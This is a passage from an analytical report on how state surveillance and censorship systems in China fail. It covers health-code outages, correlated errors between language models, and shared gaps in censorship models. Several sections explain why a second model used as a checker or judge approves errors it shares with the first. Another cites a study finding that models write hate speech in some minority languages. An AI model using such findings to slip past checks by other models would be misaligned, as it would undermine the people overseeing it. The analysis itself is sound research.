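The crashes weakened Xi'an's own efforts to control the outbreak. The city had promised to reach zero new cases by 4 January, but on that day the broken app kept people from being tested, so the city missed infections it should have found. Residents gained no freedom from the crashes, because the controls on movement failed closed, blocking people by default.

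### Smaller crashes and paper backups

Health codes had been breaking down almost since they were introduced. Hangzhou's code failed during the morning rush hour on 20 February 2020, and the codes of Hebei province and the city of Kunming were down for hours about a month later. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* describes a woman who lived through three crashes. She got past the inspectors by writing her name, address, phone number and identity number on a paper form, but inspectors elsewhere refused to let anyone in.

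Beijing's health code failed for about an hour on 26 January 2022, and for longer in the Alipay app. Global Times' *Beijing health code briefly crashes as city launches mass testing* (2022) reports that some residents missed a test because of the failure. The app still responded, but it showed no record of people's test results. A guard who saw that message could not tell whether the person had skipped the test or the system had lost the result.

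Shanghai had a better backup. On 9 April 2022 the city began using a new code system to register people for tests, and the system was unstable on its first day. An official admitted that the city had launched it in a rush, without first trying it at large scale. But residents could also show an identity document, read out their identity number or use a paper code. According to Global Times' *Shanghai Big Data Center apologizes for inconvenience caused by network jam* (2022), staff registered 2.04 million people for tests, 75% of them with the new code. The other 510,000 or so registered in other ways, although some of them, such as elderly people without smartphones, might have done so even if the new system had worked well.

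A new testing system in Chengdu, a city of 21 million people, failed more badly. It crashed on Friday 2 September 2022, its first day in use, and residents queued in the rain before staff sent them home untested. The city was under lockdown, and each household could send one person out for two hours a day if that person had tested negative in the past 24 hours. Without Friday's test, many would have had to stay in on Saturday. The city therefore began accepting tests up to 48 hours old (Huang 2022, *Issues resolved after crash of testing system*). It also let schools enrol pupils who had no test result from that Friday.

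According to Zhang's *Locked-down Chinese city apologises after mandatory Covid testing system crashes*, the city apologised, blamed an unexpected rush and promised to stagger testing times. Its temporary solution needed no computers, because officials only had to change the rule that the broken system was meant to enforce.

Guangxi, a region in southern China, prepared for such failures. On 10 January 2022, six days after Xi'an's second crash, it introduced a health code that switched to an offline mode if the system or network failed. The offline mode showed the person's latest saved code, according to China Daily's *Guangxi launches China's 1st offline health code* (2022). Someone exposed to the virus after that code was saved could therefore still show a green one. Guangxi accepted slightly looser controls during a failure so that people could keep moving.

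### Why a broken permit system confines people

People had to show a health code to prove that they were allowed to enter. When the system stopped working, nobody could prove it, but the rule against entering without a code still applied. Guards also had a personal reason to be strict, because they might be punished for letting in an infected person but usually faced no penalty for turning away a healthy one.

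With a watch list, by contrast, people may pass unless the system flags them. One outage could therefore free people from surveillance and stop them from boarding a train.

A permission system that fails closed, denying access when it breaks, is safer for a ruler who fears losing control, but the public notices the failure. People who walk past a dead camera have no reason to complain, but Xi'an's residents could see that the app was broken and knew which bureau ran it.

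Permission systems can also fail open if they give wrong answers. *China's Nucleus Huaxi Lab Is Exposed for Logging Incorrect Covid-19 Test Results* (Le and Xu, 2022) reports that in November 2022 a laboratory in Lanzhou uploaded negative results to the health codes of people who had tested positive. The health code system seems to have worked normally, but the false results could have let infected people into buildings that should have kept them out. A district government had to discover the error, whereas a crash would have been obvious within minutes.

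Simple mistakes can also produce bad data. In the same month, staff errors put abnormal information about residents of one district on a testing platform in the city of Shuozhou (Zhou, 2022, *Operational errors blamed for abnormal information in Shanxi nucleic acid test*).

### How far the failures spread

The table compares the main breakdowns since 2014.

| Breakdown | Duration | Area | Open or closed? | What happened meanwhile |
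|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Firewall, January 2014 | 24 minutes of false answers, with longer disruption | National | Closed | Providers cleared the stored answers by hand |
| Xi'an, December 2021 | Most of a day | City | Closed | Staff photographed identity cards |
| Xi'an, January 2022 | 1.5 to 2 hours | City | Closed for movement | Many residents could not get tested |
| Beijing, January 2022 | About an hour, longer on Alipay | City | Closed | Some residents missed tests |
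| Shanghai, April 2022 | More than a day for one app | City | Partly closed | Residents used identity documents or paper codes |
| Chengdu, September 2022 | One evening | City | Closed | The city accepted older tests |
| Lanzhou, November 2022 | Unknown | One laboratory's results | Open | A district government found the error |
| Great Firewall, August 2025 | About 74 minutes | National, foreign sites only | Closed | Users waited |

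The health-code failures stayed local because provinces and cities ran separate systems. When Xi'an's code crashed, Beijing's kept working. The two national failures both involved the Great Firewall, which filters traffic for the whole country. This supports the view that fragmentation limits the spread of outages. But fragmentation didn't stop similar outages from recurring, because Xi'an, Shanghai and Chengdu each built their own system and all underestimated demand.

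None of the reports describes a loss of political control. Xi'an's lockdown continued, and people directed their anger mainly at city officials. Chengdu made the largest concession, allowing residents to use a test that was one day older. But each failure was short and affected only one system, and police and neighbourhood staff were still at work.

The crashes in Xi'an and Chengdu weaken the argument that servers, unlike soldiers, rarely fail because of a crisis. Both cities' systems failed because an emergency had multiplied the demand for them. The comparison with a police model during unrest is imperfect, because millions of residents had to use the health codes at once, whereas only officials would use a police model. A censorship model is a closer match, because its workload also depends on what the public does.

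### Failures the public cannot see

Closed failures are probably overrepresented in the public record. Crowds outside a subway station are hard to hide, and in 2025 Wu learned of the firewall's block from users who could not open websites. State media could also report the health-code crashes as the fault of a city bureau. The police have much less reason to announce that a watch list has stopped working, because that would tell people when they could escape detection. The true share of open failures could therefore be much higher than one in eight.

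The record is also weakest for the systems most relevant to AI. Most of the known cases date from the pandemic, before police and city offices began announcing that they used DeepSeek. A failure of the public DeepSeek chatbot would be easy to notice, but it would not necessarily affect a police bureau that runs its own copy. If that copy failed, or began to misjudge one group of people, perhaps only the bureau's officers and suppliers would be able to notice, and what happened to Liu Jun would give them good reason to keep quiet.

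## Do models built by different developers fail independently?

A police force worried about blind spots in DeepSeek could also run each file through a model from another developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen would help only with files that it got right and DeepSeek got wrong. Models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, so a second model catches fewer errors than its accuracy suggests. It still catches some, but the evidence gives only a rough idea of how many.

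### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority's answer. This can make a system extremely reliable if the versions fail independently. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs into the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

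In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

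The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If their failures had been independent, these failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Programs written thousands of kilometres apart still failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

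The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

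The experiment covered one short program, written by students. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than independence would imply. Trained models also go wrong in different ways from hand-written programs, so the tenfold figure does not carry over to them. But the experiment still shows that keeping developers apart is not enough to make their products fail independently.

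### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why this happens. For each input, let θ be the share of versions programmers might write that would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their versions fail on that input is θ². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. If the versions failed independently, the chance would be only the square of the average. The variance is therefore the excess in joint failures, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

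Models built by different developers can make the same mistakes even if the developers copied nothing from one another, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose that one police file in ten is hard, perhaps because a witness speaks in dialect. Each model has a 41% chance of misjudging a hard file and a 1% chance of misjudging any other, so it misjudges 5% of files on average. Two separately built models will both misjudge 1.69% of files, almost seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. Four will all misjudge about 2,800 files in a million, compared with about six if their errors were independent.

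Adding models can make a majority vote worse. Suppose that 60% of all the models developers might build would misread a certain dialect. A vote among three of them, chosen at random, would be wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 would be wrong about 83% of the time, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a majority that misreads the dialect.

Voting can still be worthwhile if hard inputs are rare and most versions handle them. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a single version fails on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. A vote among five versions makes failure about 100 times less likely. If the versions failed independently, it would be more than 100,000 times less likely.

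How hard an input is also depends on who builds the models. A dialect may be hard for current models only because their developers all trained them on text with little of it. In that case, a model trained on recordings from Lin's neighbourhood could give a useful second opinion on her file, but another general-purpose model might not.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two large collections of multiple-choice test results. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

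| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models in the Hugging Face collection and 97.5% of those in HELM agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random among the wrong answers. That is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two models with nothing in common might both name Sydney as the capital of Australia. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions, as Jo and colleagues found in their work on monoculture.

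With other measured factors held equal, having the same developer increased the agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points in the Hugging Face collection and 2.2 points in HELM. Having the same base architecture (the model's underlying design) increased it by 7.6 points in the Hugging Face collection, the only one with data on architecture.

More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In HELM, this agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, six times the effect of having the same developer. In the Hugging Face collection, the increase was only five points. If this pattern holds generally, an agency that chooses the two most accurate models on the market may end up with models that make unusually similar mistakes.

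But the link between accuracy and shared errors may partly come from the tests. Strong models get only the hardest questions wrong, and these may have especially tempting wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

A buyer cannot always tell which models are related. In HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A ministry that bought such a pair would gain almost no protection against mistakes from using two suppliers.

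The researchers also used 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and then simulated a job market. Each firm picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap. Still, if 20 police offices each watched the quarter of residents that its own model rated most dangerous, a similar share of people might go unwatched by all of them.

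### When one model checks another

The October 2025 guidelines for Chinese government offices list cross-checking answers among several models as one safeguard against false output. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this by grading other models with one model's answers as the key.

Each judge model marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, sometimes especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions that it had got wrong itself.

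If a police office used a second model to check the first and both had the same fault, the second would approve the first's error. An officer who saw that both had rated Lin dangerous would trust the rating more than if only one had. A second model from another company would help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

### Choosing a model that really differs

A developer's name is a poor guide to how different its model is from others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a test that uses only the models' written output. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They then used a file compressor to measure how different each pair of models' answers were.

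A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have similar patterns, the two compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone. The researchers also shuffled the text and compressed it again to remove the effect of models using some characters more often than others.

The same 38 models answered questions from ten families of tests. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They adjusted for the models' error rates and for how tempting each wrong answer was, so a score of 0 meant no more shared failure than chance and 1 meant the maximum possible. The most similar group of pairs scored 0.167 on average, and the most different fifth scored about half as much, 0.086. Grouping pairs by differences in what their answers meant did not help to identify those that shared fewer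 failures, because the average scores were nearly the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

An agency could therefore run a test like this before choosing a second model, without access to anyone's training data. But even the most different pairs shared more failures than chance predicts, and the link between difference and shared failure was fairly weak. After the researchers controlled for ability and meaning, the rank correlation was −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect link. It was negative in all ten test families but clearly different from zero in only four. The researchers did not test whether combining dissimilar models produces better decisions. They also discarded the few answers with more than 20 Chinese characters, so a Chinese agency would need to repeat the test in Chinese.

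### How much are three opinions worth?

Suppose that *n* models each give Lin a risk score and the police use the average. Each model's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, *r*. The sum of the errors then contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

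With *m* independent models, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of models:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Three models are equivalent to three independent ones if the correlation *r* between their failures is 0, and to a single model if it is 1. As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

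In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors, *r*, was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models seemed to have seen in training. If *r* is 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.3.

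Models could produce this result without sharing a peculiar way of thinking. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, so the errors are all negative. If two forecasters independently chose a random probability for every question, and half the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75. The figure of 0.77 correctly shows that averaging the three models removed little error, but much of that error may have come from the uncertainty of the events.

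Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if the earlier research measured errors the same way and on similarly uncertain events. There is clearer evidence that the models share a bias, since all three overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points, which the formula does not capture because it measures only the scatter of errors.

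Kim and colleagues' 60% cannot be used as *r*, because it doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the questions and *r* is 0. If they miss exactly the same questions, *r* is 1. In either case, they could give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss. For a yes-or-no decision, the measure is useless, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

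The résumé experiment comes closer to measuring *r*. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between the models' ratings and people's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, three models would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. But any oddity in the human ratings would push both models' apparent errors in the same direction and raise the correlation.

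### How many misses would a second model catch?

Police and censors often need a decision rather than an average score. Suppose two models each miss a share *q* of the cases they should catch, and their misses have correlation *r*. If one model misses a case, the other also misses it with probability *q* + *r*(1 − *q*). The second model therefore catches a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) of the first one's misses. The table uses a miss rate of 5%.

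| Correlation | What three averaged models are worth | Share of one model's misses that another catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 0.24 | 2.0 | 72% |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0% |

The 0.24 figure is the average correlation between different models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. That study found a higher correlation for two models built from the same base, and at that level the second would catch only about 60% of the first one's misses. Nobody knows which correlation applies to police work. At 0.24 a second model would stop most individual errors, but at 0.77 it would let most of them through.

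### Fifteen models take a test on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting by giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

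Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested, whose average score was 74.6%. They conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. An agency that started using models on an unfamiliar dialect might not know that, and a vote would then be a reasonable choice. The vote also counted the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, as much as the strongest, so a vote among only the better models might have done better.

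The study also reports that 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and describes this as knowledge that the group has but cannot extract by voting. That description seems too generous, because if 15 people guessed every answer at random, at least one would be right about 98.7% of the time.

All 15 models answered 95 questions correctly and all 15 got five others wrong, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. At least one of the five depended on a document that the models had not received. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or new situations. The Colombian results suggest limiting this advice to such situations, because an agency that checked every unanimous answer would mostly confirm correct ones.

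### What could link China's models?

Six of the 15 models in the Colombian test were Chinese. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 scored 85.6% and GLM 4.6 scored 79.0%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 75.4%, DeepSeek V3.2 at 72.8%, and two versions of Qwen at 70.8% and 67.2%. The differences in score prove that the models did not all make the same mistakes. GLM 5.2 got 39 more questions right than DeepSeek, so it must have been right on at least 39 of the 83 that DeepSeek missed. A model with a higher score always answers some of the other's missed questions correctly, however much the two have in common.

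Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. GLM 5.2 fell into a group with the strongest American models rather than with the other Chinese ones. The grouping is weak evidence about shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two models that each score 86% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 72% of the questions.

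One reason to expect Chinese models to share some mistakes is their training text. Spiro suggests overlapping web data as a possible cause of the errors he found, though he did not test this. In China, censorship may add to the overlap. Anyone who collects text from the Chinese internet gets mainly what the censors have left up, so developers may all lack examples of the speech that the police most want a model to recognise. Missing text can leave different models with the same weakness. Most commercial models are weak in Uyghur and Tibetan, for example, so replacing one with another would not help much.

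Developers also train models on other models' answers, which can pass on mistakes as well as skills. DeepSeek did this openly when it made the smaller versions of R1. Other developers may do it without saying so, and then a buyer could not tell from the brand that two models had been trained on the same model's answers.

Similar designs may matter too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Many models in the Hugging Face collection are openly available, and some people publish adapted versions of them. Two models with the same architecture may therefore have the same original weights, so the extra 7.6 points of agreement could come from the weights rather than the design. A company that copied only DeepSeek's design and trained its own weights on different data might share fewer mistakes with DeepSeek's models.

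Models from different Chinese developers may also fail together because China requires all generative AI services to undergo political testing. An officer might ask for a summary of Lin's file, which describes a protest on a forbidden subject. If DeepSeek refuses because its developer trained it to pass these tests, Qwen may refuse for the same reason. Switching models would not solve the problem, though the agency could retrain both to answer.

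Testing can also make models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If Chinese developers all test with similar questions, they will fix the faults those questions reveal and leave the others in place. Knight and Leveson avoided this in their experiment by giving each program a different set of 200 tests. Chinese developers who wrote their questions independently would be closer to that arrangement, even if they all covered the same official risk categories.

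None of these arguments shows how strongly the errors of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi are correlated. To measure this for censorship, researchers would have to give all four models the same politically sensitive Chinese posts and count how often they misjudged the same ones. The results on Colombian law are a poor substitute, because Chinese censorship and China's political tests probably had little effect on them.

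### From test questions to police files

A multiple-choice question has a known answer, but the agency may never know whether Lin is dangerous. If the police detain her because of a high rating, nobody will learn what she would have done otherwise. The agency may therefore be unable to calculate how often its models are wrong together, even if it keeps perfect records of their recommendations.

The way an agency adapts its models can also make their errors more or less alike. A police force might retrain DeepSeek and Qwen on the same old files, in which officers had rated everyone from one village as a threat. Both models could learn that prejudice, even though neither developer introduced it. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with shared training records point to the same danger. To make the two models' errors more independent, the force would need different files or different people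 to label them, as well as different developers.

Even two models with completely independent errors would still stop together in an outage if they ran in the same data centre.

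## If citizens find a gap in one censorship model, does it open everywhere?

Suppose Lin posts about her land dispute in the local dialect, and the post stays up because the platform's model misreads it. Her neighbours copy the wording, and some of them post it on other platforms. Platforms with their own censorship systems may well remove these posts, but if every platform runs the same model, the posts will probably stay up on all of them until somebody repairs the model or adds a local filter.

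### How a gap spreads

Nobody in this example was trying to evade the censors, and Lin may not know that they would normally have removed her post. People learn what a platform allows by seeing what others post without consequences.

But a post can stay up without many people seeing it. Ryan and colleagues report that platforms can push risky posts down the search results, bury them in comment threads or show them to only a few users. If that happened to Lin's post, hardly anyone would copy it.

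Censors also find a gap more easily when many people use it. Compliance teams watch for sudden rises in sensitive words, and the duties in job advertisements for human reviewers include telling engineers about new slang and coded political references. Censors may overlook a phrase for months if 20 people use it, but they will probably notice if 20,000 use it in one evening. So the gaps that last longest are probably those that few people use.

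### When every company had its own list

In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (2015), Jeffrey Knockel and colleagues extracted the lists of banned words from four Chinese social video platforms. According to Lantern, an online collection of censorship research, they found 42 lists with 17,547 different keywords and very little overlap between companies. An earlier comparison of two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, found that they shared only 3% of their keywords.

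Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) tracked three of the four video platforms for longer and again found uneven censorship, although researchers had assumed that companies followed uniform guidelines. The Open Technology Fund puts the total at 19,464 different keywords between February 2015 and October 2016. Some had nothing to do with politics, and companies also banned the names of their competitors, according to a summary by the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP).

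These figures probably exaggerate how often one platform removed what another had missed. Two companies can ban different words and still delete the same post if it contains a word from each list. The lists also shared a weakness, because companies often added words only after something had happened. When no company had foreseen a news event, the words for it might be missing from every list at once, and each company then had to add them itself.

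### Henan's separate firewall

At least one Chinese province has built its own filter in addition to the national Great Firewall. In August 2023, people in Henan began reporting that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in China. In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) rented servers in Henan's capital and six other Chinese cities to find out why. They found devices in Henan that block traffic leaving the province, even when it is going to another part of China.

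They found no such devices in the other six cities. A network engineer in neighbouring Hebei told Radio Free Asia (2025) that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had run similar systems for at least four years, but this is one person's account.

In July 2024, Wu and colleagues tested 10,000 popular web addresses. The national firewall blocked about 479 of them and Henan's blocked 122. Together they blocked 594, so only about seven were on both lists. Two lists of those lengths drawn at random from the 10,000 would share about six. On that day, knowing that one firewall blocked a site barely helped predict whether the other did.

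The lists look less separate over a longer period. Between December 2023 and March 2025, the researchers repeatedly tested 227 million addresses. Henan's firewall blocked 4.2 million of them at some point and the national one about 742,000, with 479,000 appearing on both lists. The shared addresses make up almost two thirds of the national list, whereas two random lists of the same lengths would share only about 14,000. Wu and colleagues call the lists largely independent. They put the overlap at under 9% of all blocked addresses, although their totals imply nearly 11%. Either percentage is low mainly because Henan's list is so long.

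Henan added and removed rules quickly, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests. In daily tests of the million most popular addresses, half of the sites Henan blocked were blocked for 21 days or less. More than half of those on the national list were blocked on all 256 days of testing.

Henan's censors also seem to have had different priorities from the national censors. Business and computer sites made up about 41% of the classifiable sites on Henan's list, while pornography and news made up about 47% of the national list. Wu and colleagues suggest that Henan was worried about its own financial scandals, which had led to mass protests in 2022. A province that replaced its own filter with a national model might lose this focus on local problems unless officials added it back.

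### What platforms add to a shared model

Small companies that now buy a censorship tool instead of writing their own lists may share a model, but they can use it differently. Baidu, for example, lets customers set different checks for forum posts and live streams, and run the system on their own servers.

Baidu's system uses probabilities to decide whether to block a post, slow its spread or put it in a queue. Suppose the shared model gives Lin's post a 40% chance of breaking the rules. A forum that blocks everything above 30% would remove it, while a video app with a limit of 60% would not. But if the model misreads the dialect so badly that it gives the post a 2% chance, no practical limit would catch it. Stricter limits can therefore close a gap only where the model already gives posts a noticeable chance of breaking the rules.

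A local list of banned words can catch the post even if the model labels it harmless with high confidence. Human reviewers can too, but they spend most of their time on posts that the model flags as borderline or risky, so they may never see this one. They would be more likely to find it through a spot check or after a sudden rise in similar posts.

Some evidence suggests that copying a model's weights also copies its censorship behaviour. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 censored its answers in several languages, and models trained on R1's answers did the same. The same research found differences between DeepSeek's online service and copies that people ran themselves. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, puts a separate filter in front of its Kimi K3 model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that this filter blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical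 of China before the model could answer them. A downloaded copy of Kimi would presumably run without the filter. These studies tested what chatbots would answer or write, not which posts a platform would delete, but copying a moderation model should copy its gaps too.

### Would different models leave the same gaps?

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found limited overlap in what different models refused to discuss. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the material on subjects sensitive in China, while OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5.2% of it. The filter therefore caught at most about a sixth of what DeepSeek refused.

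This comparison probably understates how similar two Chinese censorship tools would be. OpenAI built its filter to find violence, hatred and sexual content, and most of what it flagged was violence, whereas Tencent and Baidu have to enforce the same Chinese political rules. Their tools may also struggle with the same posts. *CARO* (2026), which trains models to moderate content, uses a Chinese dataset in which political posts are one of two especially difficult groups because many are ambiguous. Because models from different developers tend to share mistakes on hard cases, some gaps could open on every platform even if each bought a different tool.

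### Gaps that nobody has to look for

Someone writing to a relative in Uyghur may get past a censorship model without trying to, because most commercial models handle Uyghur poorly. Ryan and colleagues report that millions of internet users in China post in minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, though not all of them speak or read their group's language.

Wen-Yi, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, tested six Chinese and four Western models. They showed each model 101 texts in each of four minority languages and asked it to name the language. Most models could not identify Uyghur, and all of them did badly on Kazakh. Most recognised at least 75% of the Tibetan texts, but on multiple-choice comprehension questions about Tibetan passages, most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

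In one test, Chinese and Western models were strong and weak in much the same languages, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two groups' average scores across all the languages tested. All ten models were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, so larger and newer ones may do better.

Newer evidence comes from *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, a prize-winning student essay by Lopez that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in November 2026. The law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires internet companies to delete posts that undermine "ethnic unity", keep records of them and report them to the authorities. Lopez argues that this requires more than AI can yet do. The models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. This shows that their safeguards are weak in those languages, but the same models might still recognise hate speech in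 other people's posts.

DeepZang, which its developer calls the first large language model for Tibetan, came out in March 2026 and may help close the gap. Its training material includes nearly 70 million pairs of matching Tibetan and Mandarin texts, according to Tibetan Review's *China launches 'World's first Tibetan large language model'* (2026). The International Campaign for Tibet's *Deepzang* reports that when people asked in Tibetan about the Tibetan national anthem or self-immolation protests, the model's replies directed them to ask about "legally compliant content". Users also complained about translation errors. An upgrade that began in October 2026 is meant to prepare the model for uses including "grassroots governance", according to Global Times' *China's first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (2026).

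Lopez finds that the state's progress with minority languages has not reached the commercial models people use. Until it does, platforms have to rely on human reviewers, and some already advertise for ones who read Tibetan and Uyghur. A platform that could not find enough of them might refuse posts in those languages, which would close the gap by silencing everyone who uses them.

### Wider gaps, but perhaps shorter ones

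A shared model can also speed up repairs, because engineers have to correct only one system. One way to compare the two effects is to multiply the number of platforms with a gap by the hours it stays open after users find it. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose ten platforms have separate censors, each with one gap that takes 48 hours to repair. The gaps are open for a total of 10 × 48 = 480 platform-hours. If the ten platforms instead share a model with one gap, and its supplier repairs it everywhere in six hours, the total is 10 × 6 = 60. The table adds some more complicated cases.

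| Case | Total platform-hours | Most platforms open at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate gaps, found in different weeks | 480 | 1 |
| Ten separate gaps, of which users find only one | 48 | 1 |
| One shared gap, repaired everywhere in 6 hours | 60 | 10 |
| One shared gap, repaired in 6 hours on nine platforms and after 10 days on the tenth | 294 | 10 |
| One shared gap, repaired everywhere in 48 hours | 480 | 10 |

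Sharing a model reduces the total if the repair is fast and users would otherwise have found most of the separate gaps. If they would have found only one gap, separate censors do slightly better. The advantage of sharing also shrinks if one customer is slow to install the repair, which could happen when customers run the system on their own servers.

A shared supplier may discover a gap sooner because it can learn from the reviewers of all ten platforms. Baidu claims to use reviewers' decisions to train its models. But some customers install its software on their own servers to keep their data private, so their reviewers' corrections may never reach Baidu.

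Total platform-hours don't measure how many people can see the same message at once. Suppose each of the ten platforms has a million users, with no overlap. A call to gather in the city square on Friday could reach at most a million people before Friday if the gaps open in different weeks, but ten million in six hours if the platforms share a gap. A ruler who feared a large protest might therefore prefer 480 platform-hours spread over ten weeks to 60 in one evening.

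### When a shared model blocks harmless speech

A shared model can also block too much everywhere. Crude filters already do this on a smaller scale. According to Lantern, one of the video platforms Knockel and colleagues studied blocked runs of English letters, apparently to stop people from posting web links, which also blocked ordinary messages in English. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged a considerable amount of educational and historical material as violence.

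The errors in Henan's firewall were much larger. On some days in January and February 2024, it blocked all 5,334 Australian business addresses ending in .com.au that the researchers tested. For about two and a half weeks in February and March, it blocked all 2,075 South African addresses ending in .co.za. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rules were too broad, but they could not explain why Henan kept adding and removing them.

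If a shared model made a similar mistake, people who never discuss politics would lose posts about recipes or football. Someone whose recipe disappears from one platform may blame a bug and post it on another. If it disappears from all ten, that explanation is harder to believe, and people who had never noticed the censors might start to notice them.

People in Henan noticed their provincial firewall because the websites it blocked still opened in other provinces. If every province had blocked them, many people would probably have assumed the websites were down, at least until they heard from someone abroad. A fault in a shared model would remove this comparison within China, so people would see the effects everywhere but might find the cause harder to identify.

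What people notice also depends on what the model does with posts it wrongly flags. If it deletes them, their authors can find out and complain to one another. If it only hides them from other users, most authors will probably think nobody was interested.

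## What happens when one model's mistakes pass from surveillance to police to administration?

A shared blind spot can make several offices misjudge the same person separately. A mistake can also pass from one office to the next, because each uses the previous office's output as evidence. Lin could then lose her trading permit because of one wrong camera alert, even though the surveillance, police and licensing offices all had a chance to correct it.

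### From a camera alert to a lost permit

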